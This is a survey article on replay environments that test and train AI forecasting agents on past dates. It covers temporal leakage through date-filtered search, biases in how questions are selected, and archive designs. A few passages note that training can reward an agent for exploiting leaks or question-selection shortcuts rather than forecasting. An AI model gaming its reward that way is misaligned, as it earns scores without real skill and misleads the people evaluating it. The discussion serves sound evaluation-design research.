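# Replaying the past to train and test the long-term judgment of AI agents

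## What is a replay of the past, and why put an agent in one?

A replay is an environment that presents a past date, called the forecast date, to an AI agent as if it were today. The agent can read only what was public by then. It does its research and commits to a judgment, usually the probability that some event will happen. Because the outcome is already on record, a program can score the judgment immediately. Forecasting this way is called pastcasting. Developers use replays to compare agents and, more recently, to train them.

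The agents run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text. A language model becomes an agent when it can also act. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model picks an action, gets the result, updates its state and picks again, until it issues a forecast. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a replay environment where an agent can search dated news, open an article in full, or run code for a calculation.

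### The cost of waiting

Long-horizon judgment here means choosing under uncertainty when it takes weeks or years to see how good the choice was. Examples include backing a research programme and stocking up in case of a strike. Someone who makes one such decision a year, with a one-year horizon, gets only one outcome a year to learn from, and that outcome partly reflects luck.

Developers of agents face the same wait, which FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes for a company that builds forecasting agents. If the company changes its agent's instructions today and enters the agent in a live tournament, it has to wait some months for the questions to resolve before it can tell whether the change helped. A season has a few hundred questions. By the time they resolve, the news, the mix of questions and the rival agents have all changed too,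 and the company can't rerun last quarter with the old instructions. It can also test the change on BTF-3, its own set of 1,907 resolved questions (those whose outcomes are now known), and get graded answers to all of them within hours. Each forecast costs about $1, so running the whole set costs roughly $2,000.

Those are not 1,907 independent lessons, though, because one election or war can settle dozens of questions in the same direction. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical forecaster in 2023 that guesses the winner of the coming US presidential election and bases every other answer about 2025 on that guess. It would do very well half the time. Testing it on questions from other periods would expose this gamble, but adding more questions from the same few months would do little to help.

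In most replays, agents make forecasts rather than decisions. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), which replays three months of news day by day, gives two reasons for this choice. First, forecasting shows whether an agent's starting beliefs fit how the world behaves and whether the agent revises them sensibly as news arrives. Second, a prediction cannot change the events, so the environment can stick to what really happened instead of simulating what another action would have caused. The second reason is also the main limit of forecasting as a stand-in for decision-making, since people usually make decisions to change something.

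Still, a good probability is a large part of many decisions. A precaution that costs $20 and prevents a $100 loss is worth taking if the chance of the loss is 25%, but not if it is 15%. A forecast that is only on the correct side of 50% doesn't help with that choice. The rest of the decision takes a separate skill. Xu and colleagues point to the M6 forecasting competition, which drew attention to the difference between predicting well and deciding profitably. A few replays test something closer to a decision. *ForeSci* (2026) gives a model the research literature up to a cutoff date, has it choose research directions and draw up plans, and checks the answers against papers that appeared later.

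### The formal picture

A problem in a replay has four parts: a question q, a forecast date t, an outcome y that becomes known later, and the information I(t) available at t. For a yes/no question, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The agent returns a probability p that may depend only on q and I(t). The horizon is the time between t and the outcome.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives an example with t set at 1 July 2026. The agent must forecast whether the first official estimate of UK economic growth in the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. By 1 July the quarter is over, but the statistics office doesn't publish its estimate until 13 August. I(t) includes only information that was public by t, regardless of when the events took place, so it excludes the estimate.

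A replay can also repeat a question as t moves forward. Ye and colleagues usually choose three to ten dates during each event, and at each date the agent can search everything that was available at the earlier dates plus whatever has appeared since.

Nobody can give an agent I(t) itself, because the web as it stood on 1 July no longer exists in one place. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares possible substitutes. Today's live web still contains much of I(t), but it also contains the outcome, so an agent with free access can look up the answer instead of predicting it.

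A frozen archive is an unchanging collection of dated documents. If every page in it was captured before t, it contains nothing from after t. However, the agent can find only what the builders collected. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes BTF-2, a set of 1,417 questions. Its builders collected about 10,100 web pages per question, which is still a small fraction of the web.

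The remaining option is to search the live web now and remove whatever dates from after t or gives the outcome away. Coverage is much wider, but the filter removes some pages it should keep and misses others that it should remove. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) shows how this happens when the filter uses publication dates. Such a filter discards an undated page that anyone could have read at t. It also lets through a match preview that the publisher later rewrote as a report with the final score, because the page keeps its original date.

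Builders combine these approaches. Wang and colleagues fill about half of each list of search results from an archive and the rest with web pages that pass a screening. Tao and colleagues query commercial search services while the questions are still open and store the results. Their record includes both the pages a search would have returned at the time and what those pages contained. But someone has to start collecting before the events resolve, so this method cannot cover past dates for which nobody saved search results.

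I(t) covers only what the agent can look up. The language model also has knowledge from its training, which the environment cannot remove. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* gives the example of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which has a cutoff of July 2025 and, without web access, cannot name the winner of New York's mayoral election that November. The model can therefore make a real attempt to forecast the result. Human traders can't be tested this way on the Brexit vote, because they remember the outcome.

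So the forecast date has to come after the cutoff. This is a serious restriction because typical cutoffs are 6 to 12 months in the past, according to FutureSearch. A current model can be used to replay a few months, but replaying events from more than a year ago generally requires an older and weaker model. A faithful replay is therefore hardest to build for horizons of years, where the argument from slow feedback is strongest.

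### Scores and training signals

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, (p − y)², the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y. An agent that gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. An agent that always gives 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

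The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster does best on average by stating its true belief. Suppose events of some kind happen 70% of the time. A forecaster that always says 70% scores 0.21 on average, where lower is better. An overconfident forecaster that always says 90% scores 0.25, the same as one that always says 50%.

Calibration is a narrower measure. If an agent is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it rates at 70% happen. An agent can achieve this even if its forecasts are uninformative. Liptay and colleagues tested four agents, and the best calibrated was also the least accurate. They compare it to a meteorologist who gives London's average chance of rain every day and never looks at the radar.

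Differences between good agents are small on this scale, so the repeatability of a replay may matter as much as its speed. A developer can give two agents the same questions and documents and compare them question by question, which largely cancels out the difficulty of the questions. In FutureSearch's comparison, its own system beat the strongest agent built on a single model by 0.010, with a margin of error of about 0.003, over 1,810 shared questions. (The score pools Brier scores with a similar measure for numerical questions.) Halving that margin would take four times as many questions, and a few dozen live questions could not have separated the two.

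The same scores can also be used for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Mathematics and coding suit this method because a program can check an answer immediately. A replay extends the method to news and markets with an outcome reward, a training signal computed from what happened rather than from a judge's opinion of the reasoning.

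### From hindcasts to pastcasting

Weather and ocean scientists have long run hindcasts, in which they feed a model the known conditions of a past period and compare its output with what followed. In *Reforecasts*, Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen (2006) ran a 1998 version of a US weather model fifteen times for every day from 1979 onwards, forecasting two weeks ahead each time. Because the model never changed, the long record of its errors could show where it was consistently wrong. Traders similarly backtest a rule, such as buying companies priced at less than ten times last year's earnings, by working out from old prices what it would have returned. A trading rule has no memory of the period to erase, so in that respect it is easier to test on the past than a language model.

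*ForecastQA* (Jin, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to news text. Training a machine to forecast is hard because the correct label exists only "in the future", so the paper simulated forecasting on past events. Crowdworkers wrote 10,392 questions from news articles published in 2019, and a model could read only articles dated before each question's timestamp. The best model answered 60.1% correctly, about 19 percentage points below people.

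Many of those questions were vague. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, a dataset of 6,707 questions from forecasting tournaments, which were better, along with a news collection sorted by date. The paper also argued for training models on the past. People cannot practise judging how likely the Soviet Union's collapse looked from 1980, because they know how it ended, but a model can learn from such material. On yes/no questions, the best model reached 65% accuracy, compared with 92% for the combined forecast of the human crowd.

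Two years later the gap had narrowed. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models on 914 questions that opened after the models' cutoffs, and fetched news only up to a simulated date. The best model without news had a Brier score of 0.208. Their full system, with retrieval and some fine-tuning, scored 0.179, and the human crowd scored 0.149.

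In all three projects, a fixed procedure selected the articles. The next step was to let the agent do its own research, which requires a much larger stock of documents. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) stored tens of thousands of web pages for each of several hundred questions. Most of the environments named above followed in 2026.

### Hopes and doubts

Programmers can test code quickly, repeatedly and with few resources, and advocates want similar feedback for real events. In *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, ivy0 argues that training on self-contained tasks such as mathematics gives up the generality of learning from a wide range of text, and that forecasting would restore it. On this view, a strongly superhuman forecaster would help people and organisations make better decisions by predicting where each option leads,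 and a model trained this way would give better everyday advice. ivy0 assumes that skill at predicting events carries over to predicting the results of one's own choices.

FutureSearch expects the method to spread to research, due diligence and market analysis, where the quality of the work also becomes clear long after delivery. It adds that grading against real-world outcomes can't be contaminated, because the future appears in no training data. This is true for live questions, but in a replay it is true only for models whose training stopped before the forecast date. Each new generation of models therefore makes another stretch of the past unusable for replays with those models.

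The most immediate doubt is about temporal leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the agent. It can come through a web page, the ranking of search results, the model's memory or even the choice of question. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the last route with a visitor from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. The visitor can already grade the answer, so it must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040. An agent with leaked information seems to have better judgment than it does, and training can reward it for finding leaks.

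Another reason for doubt is that the world changes. In Autocast, questions on social topics rose from 12.6% of the training set to 28.2% of the later test set, and Zou and colleagues note that the Covid-19 pandemic may be the cause. The problem is worse in trading, where rules that made money in a backtest rarely keep making it. This can happen because the rules fitted chance features of the old data or because other traders noticed the same pattern.

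Even without leaks, what an agent learns from replays may not transfer, because it might learn habits that help only on the kinds of questions that replays contain. In 2025 Paleka and colleagues saw little evidence that good results on forecasting benchmarks bring forecasting ability that generalises. The hoped-for transfer is even broader, from questions that resolve within weeks or months to plans that run for years, and from events the agent only watches to events it helps to cause.

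## How does later information get into a replay?

The easiest way to build a replay is to give the agent an ordinary search engine with a date filter, such as Google's "before:" operator. But the engine still searches the web as it stands on the day of the test. It ranks pages with its current methods and drops those whose recorded date is after the forecast date. A faithful replay needs the results that the same search would have returned on the forecast date. The filtered results match those only if no page has changed since then, every recorded date is right, and the engine ranks old pages as it would have ranked them then.

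An agent can come across the answer by accident while searching for other information. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent placed in July 2024 and asked whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. The agent searches for "Google stock price analysis", and the search service may return an article that states what the price did, even when the service has been told to return nothing published after July.

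### An audit of two search engines

For some years, the evidence on date filters consisted of a few striking examples. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied how often later information gets past these filters, using 393 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus with outcomes between 2021 and 2025. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question. The researchers ran the queries on Google with the filter set to the day the question opened, and fetched about 100 pages per question. They repeated the process on DuckDuckGo, where 389 of the questions returned usable results. Across both search engines, they collected more than 73,000 pages.

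A language model then read each page alongside the question, the cutoff date and the known answer, and graded the leakage from 0 to 4. A page gets 0 if it has no relevant information from after the cutoff, 1 if the later information is on topic but doesn't help answer the question, and 2 if it gives a weak hint. A grade of 3 means the later information supports a strong inference or settles part of the question, and a 4 means it gives the answer.

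| Worst page found for a question | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| At least a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| At least a major signal | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

On both engines, about a third of the pages contained some information from after the cutoff. The shares per question are higher because one bad page in a hundred is enough for a question to count, so an agent that opens only five pages would run into leaks less often than the table suggests. The model's grades also contain some error. Human annotators checked 134 pages, and of the 23 that the model had graded 4, they agreed on 18 and graded the other five one step lower.

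To measure how much the leaks helped, El Lahib and colleagues had the same model forecast 93 yes/no questions from 2025. It had a Brier score of 0.242 when given only pages free of later information, hardly better than its 0.244 with no pages. It scored 0.108 when given only pages graded 3 or 4, of which there were fewer than five per question on average. (The paper's abstract gives 0.24 for the clean pages and 0.10 for the leaked ones.) But the researchers had picked the 93 questions because each had at least one page that gave the answer, and the model saw the leaked pages without the dozens of clean ones that would normally accompany them. The drop therefore shows how much leakage can improve the score on an affected question. The average effect over an ordinary test would be smaller.

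Leakage grows with the time between the forecast date and the search. Among questions with cutoffs in 2021 and 2022, 46% to 48% of pages contained later information, compared with about 27% for 2025. This is a problem for replays with long horizons, because an earlier forecast date leaves more time for later information to appear on the web.

A few weeks can be enough for outcomes to leak into search results, though. For 60 questions from September 2026, Tao and colleagues reran their recorded searches once the outcomes were known, this time with date filters on. The new results practically revealed the outcome for 43% of the questions on Serper, which passes on Google's results, 60% on Tavily and 92% on Exa. The original recordings appeared to do so for 10%, but most of those cases were facts that were already public or false alarms by the judging model. One forecasting model scored 0.224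 on recorded results from Tavily, compared with 0.194 on filtered results from after the event with Serper, 0.137 with Tavily and 0.080 with Exa, although the difference for Serper was within the margin of error. This comparison is closer to a real replay than the audit's, because the forecaster saw leaked and clean results together.

Exa's date filter removed every page that Exa dated after the cutoff but let through undated pages, which made up 61% of its results. Serper's filter let through some pages with dates after the cutoff.

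All these counts depend on language models as judges, and their judgments differ on borderline cases. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a judging model checked 2,272 results from a forecasting agent that used date-filtered search and flagged 341 of them (15%). It flagged one report about Ethiopia only because the report linked to another update dated three days after the cutoff.

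### How an old page comes to hold new facts

El Lahib and colleagues found four recurring mechanisms. The most obvious is editing after publication. One of their questions, opened on 11 November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The filtered search returned a database of North Korean missile launches, which passed the filter because it was correctly dated to 2017, when it first appeared. But its editors had kept adding launches through 2023, so an agent supposedly working in November 2021 could see the next two years of tests.

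The same search also returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing from after the cutoff. But a box of related articles beside the text included a snippet that mentioned a North Korean ICBM launch in December 2023. Many sites update these boxes, so a page can leak later information even if nobody has edited the article since it was published. FutureSearch warns that the snippets under search results can leak it too, so an agent may learn the outcome without opening a page.

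Other pages show the wrong date. For a question from November 2021 on whether another country would join NATO before 2024, the search returned a page about candidates in the 2020 US election. The page was marked as last updated in 2020, but its text included the fact that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Some builders also check the date printed on each page, but this page would pass that check too.

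The fourth mechanism is inference from what a page leaves out. One question, opened in October 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The filter let through a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025 that listed no such war, so a reader can reasonably conclude that there wasn't one. El Lahib and colleagues capped the grade for such pages at 3 because a timeline may be incomplete. This kind of leak is hard to catch with any filter that looks for sentences about later events, because the reader infers the answer from an omission.

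### Leaks that survive when every page is genuine

Even if a builder recovers every page exactly as it stood on the forecast date, the search engine still uses information from after that date to select which pages to show. Paleka and colleagues searched for "October 7" with results restricted to before 2022. Articles about conflict in the Middle East appeared prominently, although the date had no strong link to the region until the Hamas attack of 2023. A search for "June 18" with the same restriction returned ordinary material about the date and didn't even mention the Battle of Waterloo, fought on that day. Similarly, a search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 returned the city's Institute of Virology near the top.

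Each of those pages could have been available at the time, but the ranking gives a hint about which of a million old pages will turn out to matter. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect leakage in these cases but can't prove it, since nobody can rerun the 2018 search engine to compare. El Lahib and colleagues graded only what the pages contained, so their figures don't include leakage through ranking.

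Published figures can also be revised later. Enron restated several years of past earnings in November 2001, and Paleka and colleagues note that many data services no longer give the original figures. An agent that asks for Enron's 1999 profit as of early 2000 may therefore get the restated number. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* points out that a date limit on a data tool restricts which days the agent can see, but does not restore the values people saw on those days. It also notes that questions copied from prediction markets sometimes link to the market's own page, which now displays the result.

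Filtering out later information can itself introduce hindsight. Paleka and colleagues describe an article that suggested the wrong outcome before an event and that its publisher corrected afterwards. A filter that detects the correction removes the whole article, so the agent never sees the misleading version that a forecaster would have faced at the time. The remaining evidence then looks more reliable than the evidence available before the event.

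### Questions that give away their own answers

A replay can leak without any documents, because someone chose its questions after the outcomes were known. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", which a developer puts into a replay in 2025. The reasoning then goes like this:

1. On the forecast date the Queen is about 95. An honest forecaster looks at survival rates for that age and arrives at, say, 30%.
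2. The two possible answers become known at different times. A "no" is certain on the day she dies, but nobody can confirm a "yes" before her hundredth birthday in 2026.
3. The replay contains only questions that it can score. If this one is in a test in 2025, its answer is already known.
4. The answer must therefore be "no". The agent says 0% and gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while the honest forecast of 30% gets 0.09.

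The agent has done better without learning anything about the Queen's health. Bayes' rule gives the general form. Let p be the honest probability of "yes", a the chance that the question ends up in the test if the answer is "yes", and b the chance that it does if the answer is "no". Given that the question is in the test, the probability of "yes" is

ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

If a and b are equal, the result is p, and the selection reveals nothing about the answer. For the question about the Queen, a is 0, so the result is also 0. A question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can only resolve early as "yes", so b is 0 and the answer is certain to be "yes". That question comes from the dataset of Halawi and colleagues, who kept questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset had resolved early in this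 way. In another benchmark, PROPHET, at least 10% of questions became trivial.

To use the shortcut deliberately, an agent has to know roughly when its answers will be scored, so an agent that believes it is 2021 can't do it. But a model rewarded on many such questions during training could learn to answer "yes" to questions with distant deadlines without working out why that earns reward.

Questions written from news reports have a milder form of the same fault. Newspapers report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but seldom report that schools in Washington are staying open. Suppose that someone working from the news writes questions about 80% of the events that happen and 20% of those that don't. If an event had a 30% chance of happening beforehand, and a question about it appears in the test, there is a 63% chance that the answer is "yes".

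A question's wording can reveal more about later events. Daily Oracle, a benchmark made from daily news, includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask that unless a body had been found there. Another question is whether a recall of apple juice will grow to 133,500 cases, from which the agent can learn both that there is a recall and how large it may get. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they call this a subjective judgment.

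They also ran a test that depends less on opinion, in which they trained a small language model from 2021 on the earlier questions in a dataset and had it answer later ones without any documents. The model had no information about the events, so any accuracy above chance had to come from how the questions were written and chosen. On Daily Oracle it reached about 80%. (The paper's main text gives this result for yes/no questions, where guessing would score 50%, but its appendix gives it for questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%.) The model scored 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, so questions that people wrote before the events contain fewer clues to their answers.

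Later events can also keep questions out of a replay. If a company closes early in 2025, reporters stop writing about it, and a question writer who works from the news won't ask about its third-quarter revenue. That question would have been sensible in 2024, and the answer would have been zero. Leaving out such questions makes collapse look less likely than it was.

Paleka and colleagues propose using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. This rule excludes the questions about the Queen and Sudan. It also excludes every question whose deadline has not yet passed, many of which are the long-horizon questions that a replay was supposed to make testable.

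### What became of earlier claims

In 2024 several papers reported that language models forecast as well as people, or better. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* examined four of them that September. The company sells forecasts made with AI, and it disclosed that much of its work would be obsolete if the strongest claims were true. Leakage was a main objection to two of the papers. Hsieh and colleagues had compared their agent with Manifold's prices from 15 April 2024, but they ran the agent later and relied on Google's date filter to hide what had happened since. Phan and colleagues, in the Center for AI Safety's report *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, had added a filter to discard articles with obvious later information. FutureSearch still reported that the data was contaminated and that the results did not seem to hold on another set of questions.

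FutureSearch objected to the other two papers mostly for reasons unrelated to later information. Schoenegger and colleagues had used only 31 questions, and FutureSearch thought Halawi and colleagues had done careful work but given their paper too strong a title. None of the four teams defended its paper in the comments below the critique, but the comments led FutureSearch to withdraw one criticism, about the human forecasts that Phan and colleagues had used for comparison.

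None of this shows how much the scores would have changed without leaks, and Paleka and colleagues say they have no such proof. We can put a rough bound on the effect for one of the papers. If early resolution revealed the answers to 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' test, and their system went from its average error to a perfect score on all of them, its overall Brier score would have improved by about 0.007. The gap between the system and the human crowd was 0.030. Early resolution alone therefore can't have changed this comparison much, but the bound excludes any leaks through search.

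Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.108 on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark with human forecasts for comparison. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.111. Alur and colleagues checked for leakage and estimated that 1.65% of search results contained later information. In a version of the system without its final corrections, removing every forecast that a judging model had flagged for leakage changed the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on each question with at least five flags raised it to 0.1166.

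That is only partly reassuring, because the judge had caught 16 of 25 real leaks in a sample that the researchers checked by hand, so both checks left some leaks in place. The 1.65% rate is also hard to compare with the third of pages flagged in El Lahib and colleagues' audit, because Alur and colleagues examined snippets and cited passages, while the audit covered much longer stretches of each page and counted any later information, even if it was useless.

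Leakage also casts doubt on the broader claim that searching for evidence improves a model's forecasts. In the audit, pages without leaks did not improve forecasts. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) let nine models search only Reddit posts written before the forecast date, and eight of them still forecast better with the posts than without. However, the choice of questions favoured that result. The researchers first had a language model that knew the outcomes search the archive, then kept only the markets for which it found strong evidence. That model, Qwen3-32B, also had the largest relative gain, with its score improving from 0.234 to 0.179.

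Tao and colleagues' recordings are better evidence because they chose the questions and saved the search results before anyone knew the outcomes. All four models they ranked scored better with the recorded results than without them, and the improvement was statistically clear for two. One of those two, GPT-5.6 Terra, improved from 0.260 to 0.217. Search seems to help, but by much less than leaked pages did in the audit, where they improved the score from 0.242 to 0.108.

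## How is an archive of the past built and sealed?

Date filters fail because they rely on the date listed for a page, and the page may have changed since then. A builder can avoid this by using copies made before the outcome, or by checking each page's contents before the agent sees them. Both methods give the agent less material than a forecaster could have read at the time, and the designs differ mainly in which material they leave out.

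### Saving the web while the question is open

FutureSearch builds Bench to the Future by saving web pages while a question is still open, so the saved copies cannot contain the outcome. Wildman and colleagues released the first edition, with 299 questions, in June 2025. Liptay and colleagues, also at FutureSearch, later called those questions easy and correlated, and noted that most leading models had by then been trained on text from after the events.

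The second edition, BTF-2, needed far more questions, so FutureSearch automated the work. Its pipeline wrote 1,499 questions in October 2025 and looked up the outcomes in December. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes the instructions for one of the checks, in which a language model goes through a checklist of possible ambiguities and rates the question "bad", "meh", "good" or "great". Only the top two ratings mean the question is fit for a public tournament.

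FutureSearch reports that agents looking up outcomes struggle to establish that something did not happen, especially an obscure bureaucratic step, because finding no search results is weak evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 checked data against old copies of pages, while Gemini 3 Pro tended to believe the snippets under search results. Resolving a question wrongly gives the better forecast the worse score, so Liptay and colleagues removed questions whose criteria were ambiguous, whose resolution might be wrong, or whose outcome someone could have known before the question was asked. They also removed questions whose dates of writing, saving and resolving were inconsistent, which left 1,417.

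Each BTF-2 question has between 6,000 and 19,000 saved pages. The archive holds 16.2 million documents, but only 8.7 million are unique because related questions share sources. A typical agent reads only 5 to 20 pages in full for a forecast.

FutureSearch has published two different sizes for the third edition, BTF-3. The company's article on iterating without waiting lists 1,907 questions (1,515 yes/no and 392 numerical), as does Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results. FutureSearch's *Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3)* (2026), a results page whose tournament record runs into November 2026, lists 2,386 (2,015 yes/no and 371 numerical). The larger figure is current. The number of numerical questions fell while the total grew, so FutureSearch must have dropped or reclassified some old questions as well as adding new ones. The forecast dates are in late April and May 2026.

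Agents search the archive through a program called RetroSearch, which imitates Google. For each query, it does the following:

1. It sends the query to Serper, which returns Google's current results.
2. It looks for a stored copy of each page in those results, in its own database and in other archives.
3. It drops every page for which it has no stored copy.
4. A small language model writes new snippets from the stored text, replacing Google's.
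5. It returns the list in Google's usual format.

The third and fourth steps block the edited pages, updated sidebars and revealing snippets that get past date filters. FutureSearch may save a page after the forecast date, as long as the question hasn't resolved, so it also gives each question its own date limit. The server enforces this limit whatever the agent asks for.

In the first step, today's Google still chooses and orders the results, so hindsight can leak in through the ranking. Wang and colleagues also point out that the same query can return different results in different runs, even though the stored pages stay the same. These steps also imply that if Google no longer lists a page, the agent can't find it by searching, even if RetroSearch has a perfect copy.

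In *Deep Research Bench*, Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) introduced RetroSearch, an archive of stored web pages, with 89 research tasks. They found that agents using the archive performed about as well as agents on the live web. Skilled people had already worked out the answers to these tasks, so the result is stronger evidence that the archive contains the pages agents need than that it keeps out later information.

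The main drawback of this design, as with Tao and colleagues' recordings of search results, is that each new period needs a new collection, planned in advance.

### Collections that already carry dates

Other builders start from a collection that someone else made for another purpose. Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes copies of web pages, continuously crawls news sites for a collection called CC-News and records when it fetched each page. Builders can use these copies to replay any date the crawl covers, even if nobody had planned to replay it at the time.

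Wang and colleagues seal the archive in their environment, FABench, by capture time. For a forecast date of 1 July 2026, it holds about 20.1 million English news pages that the crawler fetched before that day. Each page was public by then, and its text can't have changed since, so nobody has to check the pages one by one. The search tool ranks pages by how well their words match the query and gives rare words more weight. It counts word frequencies only in documents from before the forecast date, so later events can't affect the ranking, and a repeated query returns the same results.

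CC-News misses many sites, and news is only part of what a forecaster reads. To fill these gaps, Wang and colleagues add 684 Wikipedia articles on the people and topics in their questions, using the last version of each from before the forecast date. They get the rest of their material from a screened search of the live web.

Forecast-Dojo also uses CC-News, with about 18.8 million articles, but Ye and colleagues date them differently. They use the publication date in the page's code for 58.6% of the articles, the date of last modification for 28.3%, and the time of the crawl for the remaining 13.1%, where neither date was usable. Publication dates make an article available on the day readers first saw it, even if the crawler arrived a week later. But if a newspaper publishes an article on 3 March and adds a result on 9 March without changing the date in the code, and the crawler fetches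 the page on 10 March, an agent placed on 4 March can read the result. The agent can't see edits made after the crawl, so this leak is much smaller than those on the live web, where editing can go on for years.

To catch such cases, Ye and colleagues screen the articles as well as the dates. For each event, a language model writes 8 to 14 search queries, and a second model reads the 15 best-matching articles published up to two days before the market closed. The second model checks the articles for signs of the outcome and judges whether they contain enough evidence for an informed forecast. This step removed 148 of the 378 events remaining in the later set reserved for testing. The second model isn't given the outcome, so the evidence check doesn't by design favor events where the news pointed to the correct answer. But the check makes searching look more useful than it would be on questions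 the press didn't cover.

Two of Forecast-Dojo's earlier filters do use the outcome. One drops events where market prices implied near certainty in the right answer all along, but keeps those where they implied near certainty in a wrong one, which makes the market look worse than it was. The other drops events where the price changed little and showed no clear trend towards the eventual result, which makes the market look better than it was. Comparisons with market prices on these events therefore need some care.

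### Hindcast's Reddit archive

Hindcast, by a different team also led by an author named Ye, uses public Reddit posts instead of news. It takes 25 monthly collections, from January 2024 to January 2026, covering 20 Reddit communities. Removing deleted, very short and unpopular posts leaves 220,943 posts that start a discussion and about 18.1 million comments, or 18.3 million documents in total.

Every document has an exact creation time, and every database query a tool makes includes a row-level check that excludes documents created after the forecast date. Later posts never leave the database, so the agent doesn't have to be trusted to ignore them. As a second safeguard, the search index is divided by month, and the program opens only the months up to the forecast date. A later post would appear in search results only if both checks failed.

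The timestamps are reliable, but the popularity filter could let in a little hindsight. It requires a vote score of at least 5, and a post that starts a discussion also needs at least three comments. Votes and comments arrive after posting, so a prediction written just before the forecast date might be in the archive only because readers upvoted it after it came true.

The main experiment compares nine small and medium-sized open models with and without the archive, on 216 yes/no markets from the prediction market Polymarket. Searching the archive improved the Brier score for eight of the nine. Gemma-3-27B, for example, went from 0.214 to 0.184. Only R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, got worse, going from 0.256 to 0.318. Two of the eight that improved would still have done better by always answering 50%.

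Part of the improvement came from caution rather than knowledge. With the archive, Llama-3.1-8B picked the right side 60.0% of the time, down from 66.1%, yet its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.230. Ye and colleagues explain that the model hedged its wrong calls, and the Brier score penalizes a wrong answer given at 55% confidence much less than one given at 95%.

The result also depends on how Ye and colleagues selected the markets, using a model that had access to the outcomes. Of 7,913 candidates, 3,427 had a clear yes or no outcome, and the model searched for evidence on both sides of each. It gave two points for strong evidence, one for weak evidence and minus one for evidence that pointed the other way, and then compared the totals. A strong rating therefore meant that the archive supported the side that won. They chose a set with balanced outcomes and topics from the markets with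 that rating.

Suppose Reddit users lean towards the eventual winner in 60 markets out of 100 and towards the loser in 40. An agent that follows them is right 60% of the time. If the selection removes most of the 40, Reddit will seem to be an excellent source. Ye and colleagues sensibly wanted archives that cover the event, since an archive that never mentions it can't test an agent's research. But a judge who doesn't know the outcome could check for coverage, as in Forecast-Dojo. The "eight of nine" result therefore applies to markets where searching was likely to help, and is weak evidence of how often Reddit helps in general.

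Even on these markets, searching sometimes made forecasts worse. Across eight of the models, it corrected more forecasts than it spoiled in sports, awards and trading, but in entertainment it spoiled 31 more than it corrected. Nearly all the entertainment markets were on whether a song would reach number one on the Billboard chart that week, and most songs don't. The models stayed close to that base rate without the archive, but when they searched it, they found fans' excitement before a release and treated it as evidence.

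The forecast date is another weak point. Ye and colleagues set it to the day before each market closes, when some events may already be effectively decided. For markets that close after the archive ends on 31 January 2026, they use the archive's last day instead. Most of the markets are in this group, so most forecasts share a single date. The median gap between forecast and close is 23 days, so the agents usually had to forecast a few weeks ahead without news from those weeks.

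A further test suggests that last-minute posts that reveal the result don't explain the gains. For two of the models, Ye and colleagues moved the forecast date to a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each market's life. Qwen3-8B picked the right side 61.0% of the time at the quarter mark and 63.4% at the end, and its Brier score stayed near 0.21. This also means that the model gained very little from the extra months of discussion.

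### Filtering the live web

Agentic Time Machine keeps no archive. The agent searches Google and opens live pages, and a language model checks everything before the agent sees it. Chai and colleagues give this filter the question, the forecast date and the true answer. It then applies two tests:

- Does the text state or strongly imply the answer, whatever its date?
- Does it carry a date later than the forecast date, such as a publication date, an update or an event mentioned in the text?

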